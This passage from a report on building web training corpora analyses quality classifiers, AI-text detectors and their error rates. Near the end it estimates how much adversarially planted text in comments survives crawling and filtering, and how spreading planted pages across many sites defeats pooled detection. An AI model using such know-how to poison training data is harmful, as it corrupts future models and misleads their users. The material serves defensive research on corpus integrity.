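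The ordinary examples, by contrast, were almost certainly written by people, because DCLM's pool contains only pages crawled before 2023 and ChatGPT was released just a month before that year began. The classifier was therefore trained to distinguish a mixture of chatbot answers and Reddit posts from human web pages. Without the Reddit posts, this would be the same as training an AI-text detector, except that the machine-written text is labeled "good". A classifier trained this way is likely to give higher scores to chatbot-like prose, as well as to explanations and answers, whoever wrote them.

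Dolma 3 has much the same problem. Its good examples include chat transcripts, and its 30 gigabytes of ordinary examples come from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb.

DCLM's experiments can't show how large the effect is, because the four sets of good examples differ in subject, format and authorship at once. OpenHermes and ELI5 may have done best because most of the tests also consist of questions and answers. A cleaner comparison would replace the OpenHermes answers with human answers to the same questions and see which pages move up or down in the classifier's ranking.

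Such classifiers pick up accidental differences. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained one with OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers, as its good examples. OpenOrca texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier scored shorter pages higher. This bias survived one attempt to correct for length and disappeared only when the team matched the lengths of the ordinary examples to those of the good ones. The researchers did not test for machine style, but it should differ between the two sets at least as consistently as length does.

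### The same facts in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how a page's score changes when its style changes but its content stays the same. They had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B reword 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that NVIDIA had trained for Nemotron-CC.

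| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, reworded | Reworded pages newly accepted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral marks | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron marks | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's summary gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its results section gives 6%. Either figure is large relative to the roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens that FineWeb-Edu kept. If the filter accepts about 9% of the original pages, and few pages drop below the cut-off after rewording, it would accept about 15% of the reworded ones. Roughly two in five of those would be pages it had rejected before a model changed their style. Most pages would still fail, because rewording a page that lists a car park's opening hours doesn't make it educational.

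One page in the study, a customer's enthusiastic review of a chocolate and rose tea, scored 0.52. The reworded version is a neutral third-person account of "a user" preparing the tea. It scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would pass under FineWeb-Edu's rule. Rewording raised the score of an invitation to write haiku from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a teacher's worksheet on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15, presumably because its subject was already educational.

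FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest average increase, but it let through about 1% of the reworded pages at a stricter cut-off of 4, and the researchers judge it the worst of the three at keeping out such high-scoring mistakes. All three use the same embedding model, which has about 110 million parameters and accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so their similar results are weak evidence about other kinds of classifiers. The researchers did not test fastText classifiers such as DCLM's.

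Qwen wrote every reworded page, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Wikipedia's style from that of Qwen's own. The rewording may also have removed clutter that made the pages less useful. A control in which Qwen tidied the pages without imitating an encyclopedia would help separate these explanations. Still, the classifiers on average scored a model's version of the same facts above the original, and that result matters more than its cause to a corpus builder worried about machine-written text.

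#### Subject preferences

The researchers also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas with a separate NVIDIA classifier and sampled 20,000 from each. The reworded versions had a higher average FineWeb-Edu score than the originals in all 26 areas. In books and literature, three-quarters of the reworded pages scored near or above the originals' median.

The original pages' scores also varied widely by subject. Science pages scored among the highest, as expected with an educational filter, and a cut-off of 3 or 4 over-represents a few subjects. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model that is good at a low-scoring subject. Hugging Face had seen a similar pattern when it compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. The filtered corpus had many more pages on education, history, culture and politics, and fewer on business, entertainment, travel and property.

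This preference for school subjects probably removes much ordinary machine-written text, such as product descriptions and town guides, but it would protect less against planted text on history or politics.

#### What the human raters found

A classifier that imitates a large model also copies that model's mistakes. To check the large model's scores, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students each rate the same 100 pages, using the instructions Hugging Face had given Llama. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. On a six-value scale with a cut-off at 3, that is enough to change whether many pages are kept.

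The gap might be smaller on typical pages, because the 100 pages weren't a random sample. The researchers started with those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewording, then chose pages spread evenly across Llama's marks. A lower human mark also doesn't prove that a page is bad training data, given how little human judgments helped the DCLM team.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could exploit this weakness to push their agenda into web corpora. They reworded ordinary pages and didn't plant any adversarial text, so their figures don't show how much of it would get through a whole pipeline.

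### Why filtered text raises test scores

Nait Saada and colleagues tested an assumption many builders make, that a quality classifier finds more text like the good examples and that a model learns more from such text. They used RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, as the ordinary text and several well-known collections as the good text. For each collection, they trained a classifier, kept the highest-scoring fraction of the web corpus, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the result. They varied the fraction and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the school science questions, and loss on the good collection. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

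Test accuracy generally rose as the selection became stricter. With mathematical web pages as the good examples, it dropped again at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. For nearly every collection, loss on the good text fell at first and then rose, even though test accuracy generally kept improving. The strictest selections based on OpenOrca and on KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web text, produced models that predicted the good text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. Both measures improved together only when the researchers used ARC-Easy's own questions as the good examples.

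The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. If p_good(x) is the probability of a document x among the good examples and p_web(x) is its probability on the ordinary web, a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Suppose document A has a probability of 4 in a billion both among the good examples and on the web, while document B has a probability of 1 in a billion among the good examples and 0.1 in a billion on the web. A is four times as likely as B among the good examples, but A's score is 4/8, or 0.5, while B's is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A strict cut-off keeps B and discards A. The classifier thus gives higher scores to documents that are unlike the ordinary web, even if they are unusual among the good examples.

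In effect, the method also filters KnowledgePile, the good collection. The researchers confirmed this by sorting KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. Stricter selection steadily improved predictions on the highest-scoring tenth and sharply worsened them on the lowest-scoring tenth, which looks more like ordinary web text. Averaging the ten groups gives the fall and rise in loss. The highest-scoring groups also had embeddings closest to those of ARC-Easy, which explains why the test scores improved.

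They also compared the classifier with a method that samples web pages in proportion to how common similar pages are in the good collection. This method led to better predictions of the good text than the classifier did, but to lower test scores when OpenOrca was the target.

Another experiment suggests that training on more good text doesn't always produce a better model. The team used a classifier based on OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus, which gave a set large enough to train on without repetition. They then used this set as the good examples for a new classifier and kept its top 1%. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. The team does not report a model trained on the original classifier's top 1%, so some of this gain may come from the stricter cut-off alone.

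Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a ranking measures general quality. Training on cleaner data should sometimes help a model predict dirtier data better than training on the dirty data itself, because clean data are easier to learn from. This pattern mostly appeared when they made a corpus dirtier in stages by scrambling the words of more and more documents, but not when they used tiers from a quality classifier. Models trained on middle tiers sometimes predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on that top 5%, perhaps because the middle tiers are more diverse. They conclude that the scores reflect similarity in style or subject to particular tests, and they recommend using classifiers to remove bad text at scale instead of keeping only a tiny top tier. No single collection of good examples was best on every test, although OpenHermes with ELI5 did well overall.

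The formula also suggests that taking the ordinary examples from a recent crawl would weaken a classifier's preference for machine style. If a chatbot-like style appears in half of the good examples and 1% of the ordinary ones, it is 50 times as common in the good set. If the ordinary examples instead come from a crawl in which a third of pages have the style, the ratio falls to 1.5. A classifier trained against pre-2023 pages, such as DCLM's, should therefore favour chatbot prose much more than one retrained against a 2026 crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues did not try this, but it would be easy to do, since the examples are simple to replace and fastText trains quickly.

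### Machine-written share before and after scoring

A strict quality filter removes most machine-written pages because it removes most pages of every kind. Whether it lowers their share of the corpus depends on how often they pass compared with human-written pages. If the share before filtering is s, and the filter lets through a fraction m of machine-written pages and h of human-written ones, the share afterwards is

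s × m / (s × m + (1 − s) × h)

If a third of the pages are machine-written and they pass the classifier half as often as human-written ones, because many are product descriptions, their share falls from 33% to 20%. If they pass 1.7 times as often, about the factor by which rewording raised FineWeb-Edu's acceptance rate, their share rises to 46%. Both can happen in the same corpus, with the share falling among product pages and rising among tutorials.

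None of the experiments above measured m and h on real web pages. They compare test scores, token counts and the scores of reworded pages. The rewording study comes closest, but a web where every page has a Qwen version is very different from the real one. He and Govindan ran a detector on crawled pages after filtering, but they filtered with the first Dolma corpus's rules and no quality classifier.

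Researchers could run a detector on a sample from each quality tier of Ai2's public *Dolma 3 Pool* to see whether the share of text it flags rises with the quality score. They would have to correct for false positives separately in each tier, because the low tiers probably contain more of the menus and templates that confuse detectors.

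## Detecting machine-written text

A quality classifier can raise or lower the machine-written share of a corpus, but it isn't designed to control it. To do that, a builder has to estimate whether a person or a model wrote each page, which is what an AI-text detector does. Without a watermark, a detector has only the text to work from. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is, and others learn from labelled examples to tell human text from machine text. A newer type estimates how much of a text a model wrote or edited.

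### Scoring predictability

Perplexity filters tend to keep chatbot text because it is predictable, and some detectors flag it for the same reason. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters, to measure the perplexity of answers by people and by ChatGPT to the same questions. The median was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. In a second collection, the medians were 40 for the human answers and 18 for those from the open model Mistral-7B.

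Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scoring texts by their perplexity under GPT-2 Small gave an AUROC of about 0.91 on both collections, and using a version of GPT-2 thirteen times larger did little better.

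Perplexity alone confuses an unusual subject with a human author. A chatbot's page on the gearing of antique tricycles contains rare words, so its perplexity may be as high as that of a person's page about the weather. Binoculars, the detector that Visokay and colleagues ran alongside Open Pangram, corrects for this with a second language model. If a model gives a word the probability p, the word's surprise is −ln p. Binoculars computes

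score = average surprise of the words in the text / average surprise expected if a model had chosen the words

Suppose a text begins "loosen the", and model A gives the next word a 50% chance of being "spoke", 30% of being "bolt" and 20% of being "rim". The surprise of each word, which is the negative natural log of its probability, is 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 respectively. If model B wrote the next word, it would choose the same words 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the expected surprise under A would be 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.94. A word's score is its surprise divided by this expected surprise, so "spoke" scores 0.69/0.94, or 0.74, and "rim" scores 1.72.

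For a whole page, the program divides the average surprise by the average expected surprise. A perplexity of 11 corresponds to an average surprise of 2.4, and one of 44 to 3.8. If the expected averages were 2.8 and 3.5, the machine-written page would score 0.86 and the human one 1.09. The builder flags pages below a cut-off as machine-written. The tricycle page has a high surprise but also a high expected surprise, so its ratio stays low.

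Binoculars needs no labelled examples, so its developers do not have to collect text from the chatbots it is meant to detect. However, its accuracy depends on which pair of models it uses. In tests by Visokay and colleagues on English text, a pair based on the Falcon models had an AUROC of 0.87 or less, and one based on Qwen models reached only 0.70.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

A trained classifier starts from an existing language model, such as Google's BERT. Its makers add an output layer that produces one number for "human" and one for "machine", then train it on texts of known origin. If a page gets 1.2 for human and 3.4 for machine, its score is

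1 / (1 + e^−(3.4 − 1.2)) = 0.90

Pangram's commercial detector belongs to this family. Baidya and colleagues trained five such classifiers, each with a single pass over the data. Four had an AUROC above 0.99 on new texts from each collection, and the fifth reached 0.99 on one and 0.95 on the other.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate at a particular cut-off, because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks machine-written text above human text. On the ChatGPT collection, BERT had an AUROC of 0.995 but an accuracy of only 90.4% at the default cut-off of 0.5. Half of the test texts were human-written and BERT caught nearly all the machine-written ones, so it must have flagged about 19% of the human texts. A stricter cut-off would fix most of this, but the people building the filter have to choose it using human text that resembles the pages they will filter.

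Baidya and colleagues asked several language models to judge whether a text was machine-written. All of them did worse than the best trained classifiers, and they cost more to run. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 0.85 on one collection of texts and 0.91 on the other, while models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters performed close to chance.

### Estimating how much a model edited

A detector with only two labels, "human" and "machine", has no suitable label for notes that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. EditLens, a method from researchers at Pangram, sorts texts into ordered levels (human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated) and can express the result as a score between 0 and 1. Several of the counts of machine-written pages use its larger public version, the 3-billion-parameter Open Pangram model.

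A simple way to turn the levels into a score is to assign 0 to human text, 0.5 to edited text and 1 to generated text, then average these values, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives the engineer's page a 50% chance of being human, 30% of being edited and 20% of being generated, the page scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. The Pew team counted pages scoring 0.2 or higher, so it would have counted this one. A corpus builder who wants to keep lightly edited human writing could set a higher cut-off.

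Visokay and colleagues compared the two approaches on 258 English essays and scientific texts that people had written together with current language models. In the median text, the models had written 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. Their recall was nearly equal on text written by a model alone, at 72.0% for Open Pangram and 72.7% for Binoculars on RAID, a benchmark that covers many generators and kinds of writing.

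A page-level score doesn't show which parts of the page a model wrote. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on single words and sentences. The researchers had language models reword passages in 11,200 long human texts, so that models had written 36% of the average text. Predictability methods had an average F1 score of 0.46 at identifying the machine-written words, compared with 0.43 for random guessing. DeBERTa, a trained classifier, reached 0.83 on words and 0.97 on sentences. Its training passages came from the same four models and four kinds of text as the test set, so web comments from unknown models would probably be harder.

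### A million pages

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate seems good enough for cleaning a corpus. If a builder runs it over 1,000,000 pages, a tenth of them machine-written, it flags 90,000 of the 100,000 machine-written pages and 9,000 of the 900,000 human-written ones. The builder deletes these 99,000 pages, 9% of them by mistake, and the machine-written share of the remaining corpus falls to 1.1%.

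If only 1% of the pages are machine-written, the detector flags 9,000 machine-written pages and 9,900 human ones, so more than half of the 18,900 deleted pages are human. The table also shows both cases at the 72.5% recall and 4.5% false positive rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English.

| Recall and false positive rate | Machine-written share before | Pages deleted | Human pages among them | Machine-written share after |
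|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 1% | 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 (9%) | 1.1% |
| 90% and 1% | 1% | 18,900 | 9,900 (52%) | 0.1% |
| 72.5% and 4.5% | 10% | 113,000 | 40,500 (36%) | 3.1% |
| 72.5% and 4.5% | 1% | 51,800 | 44,550 (86%) | 0.3% |

If r is the recall and f the false positive rate, human pages make up more than half of the deletions whenever the machine-written share is below f / (r + f). This threshold is 1.1% for the better detector and 5.8% for Open Pangram at its measured rates. A builder should therefore not run one detector with one cut-off over the whole archive. In a crawl from 2019, almost every flag is a mistake, and deleting the flagged pages would remove one English page in 22 with almost no benefit. Skipping detection on crawls from before ChatGPT avoids that loss and saves computing.

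Another way to protect human pages is to delete only pages that two unrelated detectors both flag. Of 1.77 million old pages that contained English, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 (0.3%), about as many as independent errors would produce. They miss the same machine-written texts slightly more often than chance would predict, and from the correlation Visokay and colleagues report for RAID, both would flag about 58% of its machine-written texts. At these rates, if 100,000 of a million pages were machine-written, the builder would delete 58,000 of them and 2,700 human pages.

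That calculation uses Binoculars' recall on a benchmark. On crawled pages, the team estimated that Binoculars' recall was barely above its false positive rate, so the pair would catch far fewer machine-written pages there. Pairing Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial model would not give the same protection against machine-written pages that one model misses, because the two models tend to miss the same texts. On RAID, the commercial model missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught.

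### Unfamiliar chatbots, prompts and subjects

Developers usually test detectors on text similar to the training data. Detectors lose accuracy when the model, instructions or subject changes, and a web crawl contains the output of hundreds of models, covering many different instructions and subjects.

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, separated the effects of model, instruction style and kind of text. They took 12,000 human texts (scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions) and had seven models write a counterpart to each, under six styles of instruction. They removed stock chatbot phrases, bullet points and other giveaways. Then they trained a separate detector on each combination of the three and tested it on the others.

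Each detector was nearly perfect on the kind of text it had trained on. With one unfamiliar style of instruction, accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%. Detectors trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama models. Accuracy fell most when the subject matter changed. Detectors trained on abstracts classified news articles correctly as little as 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on reviews or on answers to questions did better on news.

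The researchers compared these drops with shifts in 80 writing features, such as verb tense and pronoun use. Abstracts contain more passive sentences than the other texts, which may help explain why detectors trained on them do poorly elsewhere. After correcting for the number of features tested, the researchers found none that reliably explained the drops between subjects. The two types of classifier also relied on different features, so a builder can't predict from the kind of page alone where a given detector will fail.

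Baidya and colleagues saw the same weakness in their two collections. When they trained the classifier RoBERTa on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on Mistral's, its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.974, but its accuracy dropped from 97% to 80%. The classifier still ranked the texts well, but its cut-off no longer separated human from machine text as accurately. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 57% because it gave most human answers in the new collection a high machine score. For someone building a corpus, this failure is worse than missing some machine text, because it deletes human pages in bulk.

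#### Wikipedia editors' tasks

Benchmarks mostly consist of whole texts that a model wrote from a short request, such as an article on a given title, but people often use models for narrower tasks. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that Wikipedia editors report using language models for: writing the opening paragraph of a section, continuing a paragraph, summarising an article and making a biased sentence neutral. Its 152,910 machine-written texts, in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, come from six models, and each text is paired with a human version.

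The table gives the accuracy of four published detectors, used without further training, on English text from GPT-4o. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Detector | Whole articles | Opening paragraph | Continued paragraph | Summary | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 97% | 56% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Desklib | 93% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| RADAR | 92% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 55% |
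| e5-small | 98% | 68% | 68% | 70% | 56% |

A detector that looks almost perfect on whole articles can be close to useless on the text editors actually produce. Some of the drop in performance may come from length, because a single sentence gives any detector little evidence. For the neutral rewrites, classifiers the team trained on the task averaged 64% on English sentences and 80% on English paragraphs.

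Training on the right kind of text recovered much of the lost accuracy. Except on single sentences, classifiers that the researchers trained on these tasks averaged between 80% and 92% accuracy. Training on the tasks also prepared a classifier for whole articles, but the reverse was not true. A classifier trained on the English opening paragraphs and summaries was 91% accurate on new ones, 93% on whole Wikipedia articles, 89% on news and 88% on restaurant and shop reviews. A classifier trained on whole articles was 100% accurate on other whole articles but 50% accurate on the editing tasks. It relied heavily on symbols that mark section headings, which a corpus builder strips out when extracting plain text.

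Quaremba and colleagues conclude that most detectors are not reliable enough to police platforms like Wikipedia automatically. This matters to corpus builders because Wikipedia is in nearly every corpus, and because much machine-written text on the open web presumably also starts from notes, a source text or somebody's draft. The better classifiers show that such text can be detected when developers have examples of it to train on.

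### Leftover chatbot phrases in a benchmark

Some benchmarks contain machine-written text that is easier to detect than what a careful publisher would post. In *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) searched DetectRL, a popular English collection of texts from four models, for openings such as "Here is", refusals to do the task, and remarks about the instructions. Of 56,000 entries, 20,325 matched at least one pattern, though a few of the matches may be false alarms. Of the entries written by Anthropic's Claude, 98.5% matched, mostly because the model introduced its answer before giving it.

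A classifier can learn these phrases instead of anything about the writing. To test this, the researchers trained RoBERTa on the Claude texts, and it classified new texts with 99.9% accuracy. They then added one typical introductory sentence to the start of 560 human-written texts, and the classifier labelled 492 of them as machine-written. A RoBERTa model trained the same way on a cleaned version of the data mislabelled only 16.

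The researchers suspect that such phrases inflate benchmark scores, but the one comparison they ran did not show this. They trained one classifier on original Claude abstracts and another on cleaned ones, then tested both on text from other models and on other kinds of text. The classifier trained on the original abstracts had an AUROC of 0.88, and the one trained on cleaned abstracts had about 0.85. The contamination made the detector easy to fool but did not make it generalize worse to new text.

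In the same comparison, with a cut-off strict enough to flag only 0.01% of human texts, both classifiers caught between 16% and 18% of the machine-written ones. If 1% of a million pages were machine-written, a detector that caught 17% of them would delete 1,700 machine-written pages and 99 human ones. Nearly all the deletions would be correct, but 8,300 machine-written pages would remain.

Leftover chatbot phrases appear on real websites when publishers paste in a chatbot's answer without reading it. A rule that searches for these phrases takes very little compute and would seldom delete human-written pages, except those that quote chatbots, such as articles about chatbots. It would catch only careless publishers, and adversaries have good reason to reread their text.

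### Recall on reworded text

Machine-written text loses some of the original model's patterns when a person or another model rewords it. Baidya and colleagues measured how this affects five trained classifiers, using 200 ChatGPT answers from one of their collections. They used a small language model to reword each answer lightly and then more heavily, and recorded the share that each classifier still flagged.

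| Classifier | Original | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| RoBERTa | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| ELECTRA | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| DistilBERT | 99.5% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| DeBERTa | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Light rewording made most of the texts slightly easier to detect, judging by AUROC, perhaps because the second model added patterns of its own. The researchers write that this held for every classifier, but their figures show DistilBERT's AUROC falling from 0.99 to 0.95 on this collection. Heavy rewording lowered every classifier's recall, by between 9 and 32 percentage points. In the million-page example with a tenth of the pages machine-written, a fall in recall from 90% to 67.5% would raise the machine-written share of the filtered corpus from 1.1% to 3.5%.

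These figures probably understate the loss in a corpus pipeline. They were measured at the default cut-off, where several of the classifiers also flagged many human answers, so a corpus builder would have to use a stricter one. The rewording model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one would presumably change more. However, the classifiers in this test were not trained on any reworded text, and detector makers can add it to their training data. With a sample of 200 texts, a figure of 91% also has a margin of error of about four points either way.

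### The limit set by similarity

Better training data can improve a detector only as long as human and machine text differ. Quaremba and colleagues cite Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues for the point that detection gets harder as the difference narrows. The 2023 work by Sadasivan's group, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, puts it as an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

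TV is the total variation distance between human-written and machine-written text. It is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes that text and the probability that the model does. It is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

TV is also the largest gap that any selection of texts can show between its share of machine text and its share of human text. A detector's flagged texts are one such selection, with the recall as the machine share and the false positive rate as the human share. So for every cut-off,

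recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the graph of recall against the false positive rate, so it can be no larger than the area under this line, with the line capped at 1. The part of the unit square above the line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under the line is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which expands to the formula above.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.68. The limit on recall is more informative for a corpus builder, because at a 1% false positive rate no detector could catch more than 21% of the machine text. Reaching 90% recall at that false positive rate is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

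Nobody can compute TV for real writing, because nobody knows the probability that a person writes a given text. But a detector's accuracy gives a lower bound on TV. On a test with equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts, accuracy can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of 89% implies a TV of at least 0.78. One of the classifiers that Quaremba and colleagues trained reached 89% on English opening paragraphs, where Binoculars reached only 56% without training. The theoretical limit therefore doesn't explain most of Binoculars' errors.

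The limit is therefore more a warning about the future than an account of present errors. Developers train models on human text and reward answers that people like, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text may well shrink, and rewording can shrink it for particular texts. TV also differs between writers and subjects. A flowery novelist may be easy to tell from a chatbot, while a person and a model asked to describe a hotel's opening hours might write the same sentence.

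### Judging many pages together

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan's group in 2023 that the limit applies to a single text. A detector that examines many independent texts from one source can do much better, because small differences add up. Enough samples will separate human from machine text unless the two are exactly alike.

Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of machine-written pages and 40% of human ones. It is nearly worthless on a single page, but a corpus builder who knows that 100 pages share an author can flag the whole group if the detector flags more than 50 of them. Machine-written groups average 60 flags and human ones 40, each with a standard deviation of about 4.9 (√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4)). The rule catches 97% of the machine-written groups and wrongly flags 1.7% of the human ones. Grouping the pages therefore widens the gap between the two rates from 20 percentage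 points to about 95.

Websites are the obvious way to group pages, so He and Govindan judged each site by 15 pages. If the detector's errors were independent, a corpus builder using Open Pangram, which has a recall of 72.5%, would catch about 97% of sites written entirely by models by requiring at least 8 of the 15 pages to be flagged.

Open Pangram's false positives cluster by website, so its errors on pages from the same site often aren't independent. If the template of a small club's website triggers the detector, it may flag every page on the site, and checking more pages will only make the corpus builder more confident in the mistake. Extracting the main text carefully, or comparing each site with its own pages from before 2022, would reduce the risk. New sites, which are the most likely to be machine-written, have no earlier pages to compare.

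An adversary can defeat pooling by spreading its text across many sites. A thousand articles on one new website form a large group, which a builder could find even with a weak detector. If each article instead appears on a different site among many human-written pages, each group contains only one planted page, and the detector has to classify it from that page alone. Comments planted under other people's articles are even harder to detect, because extracted text seldom shows who posted them.

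A corpus builder might pool detector results by subject instead of by source. If a third of long English pages are machine-written but the detector's corrected estimate for 1,000 pages about one aircraft maker is 60%, chance can't explain the difference, because the standard error is only a few percentage points. A person would still have to judge whether an adversary, an advertising agency or hobbyists with chatbots produced the pages, and for what purpose, because the method only measures how the pages were written.

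### What a detector costs to run

Corpus builders favour small classifiers because they have trillions of tokens to score. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's parameter count, so a detector with 3 billion parameters needs about 27 times as much as a classifier with 110 million, the size of BERT. Hugging Face's classifier for FineWeb-Edu is about that size, and scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens with it took 6,000 GPU hours. A 3-billion-parameter detector given the same amount of text per page would need about 164,000. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the small classifier would cost $12,000 to run and the larger detector about $330,000.

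Visokay and colleagues measured speeds of 30.1 texts per second for Open Pangram and 10.6 for Binoculars. If each detector ran at that speed on one GPU, scoring the 9.7 billion documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication would take Open Pangram about 90,000 GPU hours and Binoculars about 254,000. An average crawl has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to score, so Open Pangram would need about 14,700 GPU hours to check a crawl before deduplication.

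These sums are large for a university but modest for a company that trains big models. Training a model takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as scoring text with a model of the same size. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens would therefore cost about ten times as much as running the 3-billion-parameter detector over 15 trillion.

Builders can also reduce compute by running the detector after the other filters. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 1.3 trillion tokens, and scoring only those would take about 14,000 GPU hours. Not scoring crawls from before ChatGPT's release would make the total much lower still.

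A smaller detector would be cheaper to run but may perform worse on unfamiliar text. Visokay and colleagues also tested a 355-million-parameter EditLens classifier. The 3-billion-parameter version matched or beat it on every benchmark that neither had trained on, and the smaller one caught only 0.5% of machine-written text in languages other than English. Pangram's commercial model caught 71% of the same non-English texts, compared with 36% for Open Pangram. Because Pangram charges by the word, the team ran the commercial model on only a small sample of crawled pages and on at most 750 words of each.

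It is unclear whether any developer runs a detector over its crawl before training. Ai2's published steps for Dolma 3 don't include a detector, and a commercial laboratory that used one would have a good reason not to disclose it.

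## How much planted text survives, and how little is enough

A corpus builder who never runs a detector still removes a lot of planted text, because ordinary filters delete most pages of every kind. Graf and colleagues used a method called HalfLife to measure how much gets through. It multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts text from outsiders, that crawling and extraction preserve the text, and that the page then passes the builder's filters.

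### A planted comment's chance of reaching the corpus

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a crawl made in late 2025 and found readers' comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies, they replaced those comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the copies through the extraction program and published filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites. The table applies their rates to a million random crawled pages.

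| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain lets through 0.13% of random pages, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. A deduplication step made no difference.

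Most of the losses have little to do with the planted comment. The English filters, for example, delete a page in Polish no matter who commented on it. The filters deleted 92.8% of pages with their original comments and 94.5% of pages with planted ones, and Graf and colleagues judged the effect of swapping in planted text insignificant. The 94.5% recall therefore mostly reflects how many pages the filters delete overall. If a pool held equal numbers of both kinds of page, planted pages would still make up 43% of what remained.

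The 0.13% could be too high because it is based on all pages with comments, including those where strangers can't post. In a larger scan by the same team, visitors could post without an account on only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%. Counting only those would cut the chance to 0.03%. The researchers add that some sites may block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. But an adversary has no reason to pick pages at random, and a comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus (71.9% of 5.5%). All these figures come from one pipeline, and commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently.

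The team also tested advertising, since an advertiser can pay to place words on thousands of other people's sites, but it turned out not to be a workable way to plant text. Common Crawl saves a page without running its scripts, and most ads load only when the scripts run. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, the researchers found no text ads. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ads appeared in separate frames whose content stays out of the page's own text, and none of the text that did appear came from an advertiser.

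### Crawled pages and corpus documents

The 0.13% is the chance that one attempt succeeds, but readers can easily mistake it for the planted share of a finished corpus. Graf and colleagues encourage this mistake by comparing it with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. Their figure is a percentage of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's is a percentage of the documents left after filtering.

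An adversary who tried to plant comments on 200,000 random pages would get about 268 into the corpus. Dolma 3 draws on about 3.15 billion web documents, so roughly one in 12 million would contain a planted comment. To get surviving planted text into 0.13% of all crawled pages, the adversary would have to try every page in the crawl.

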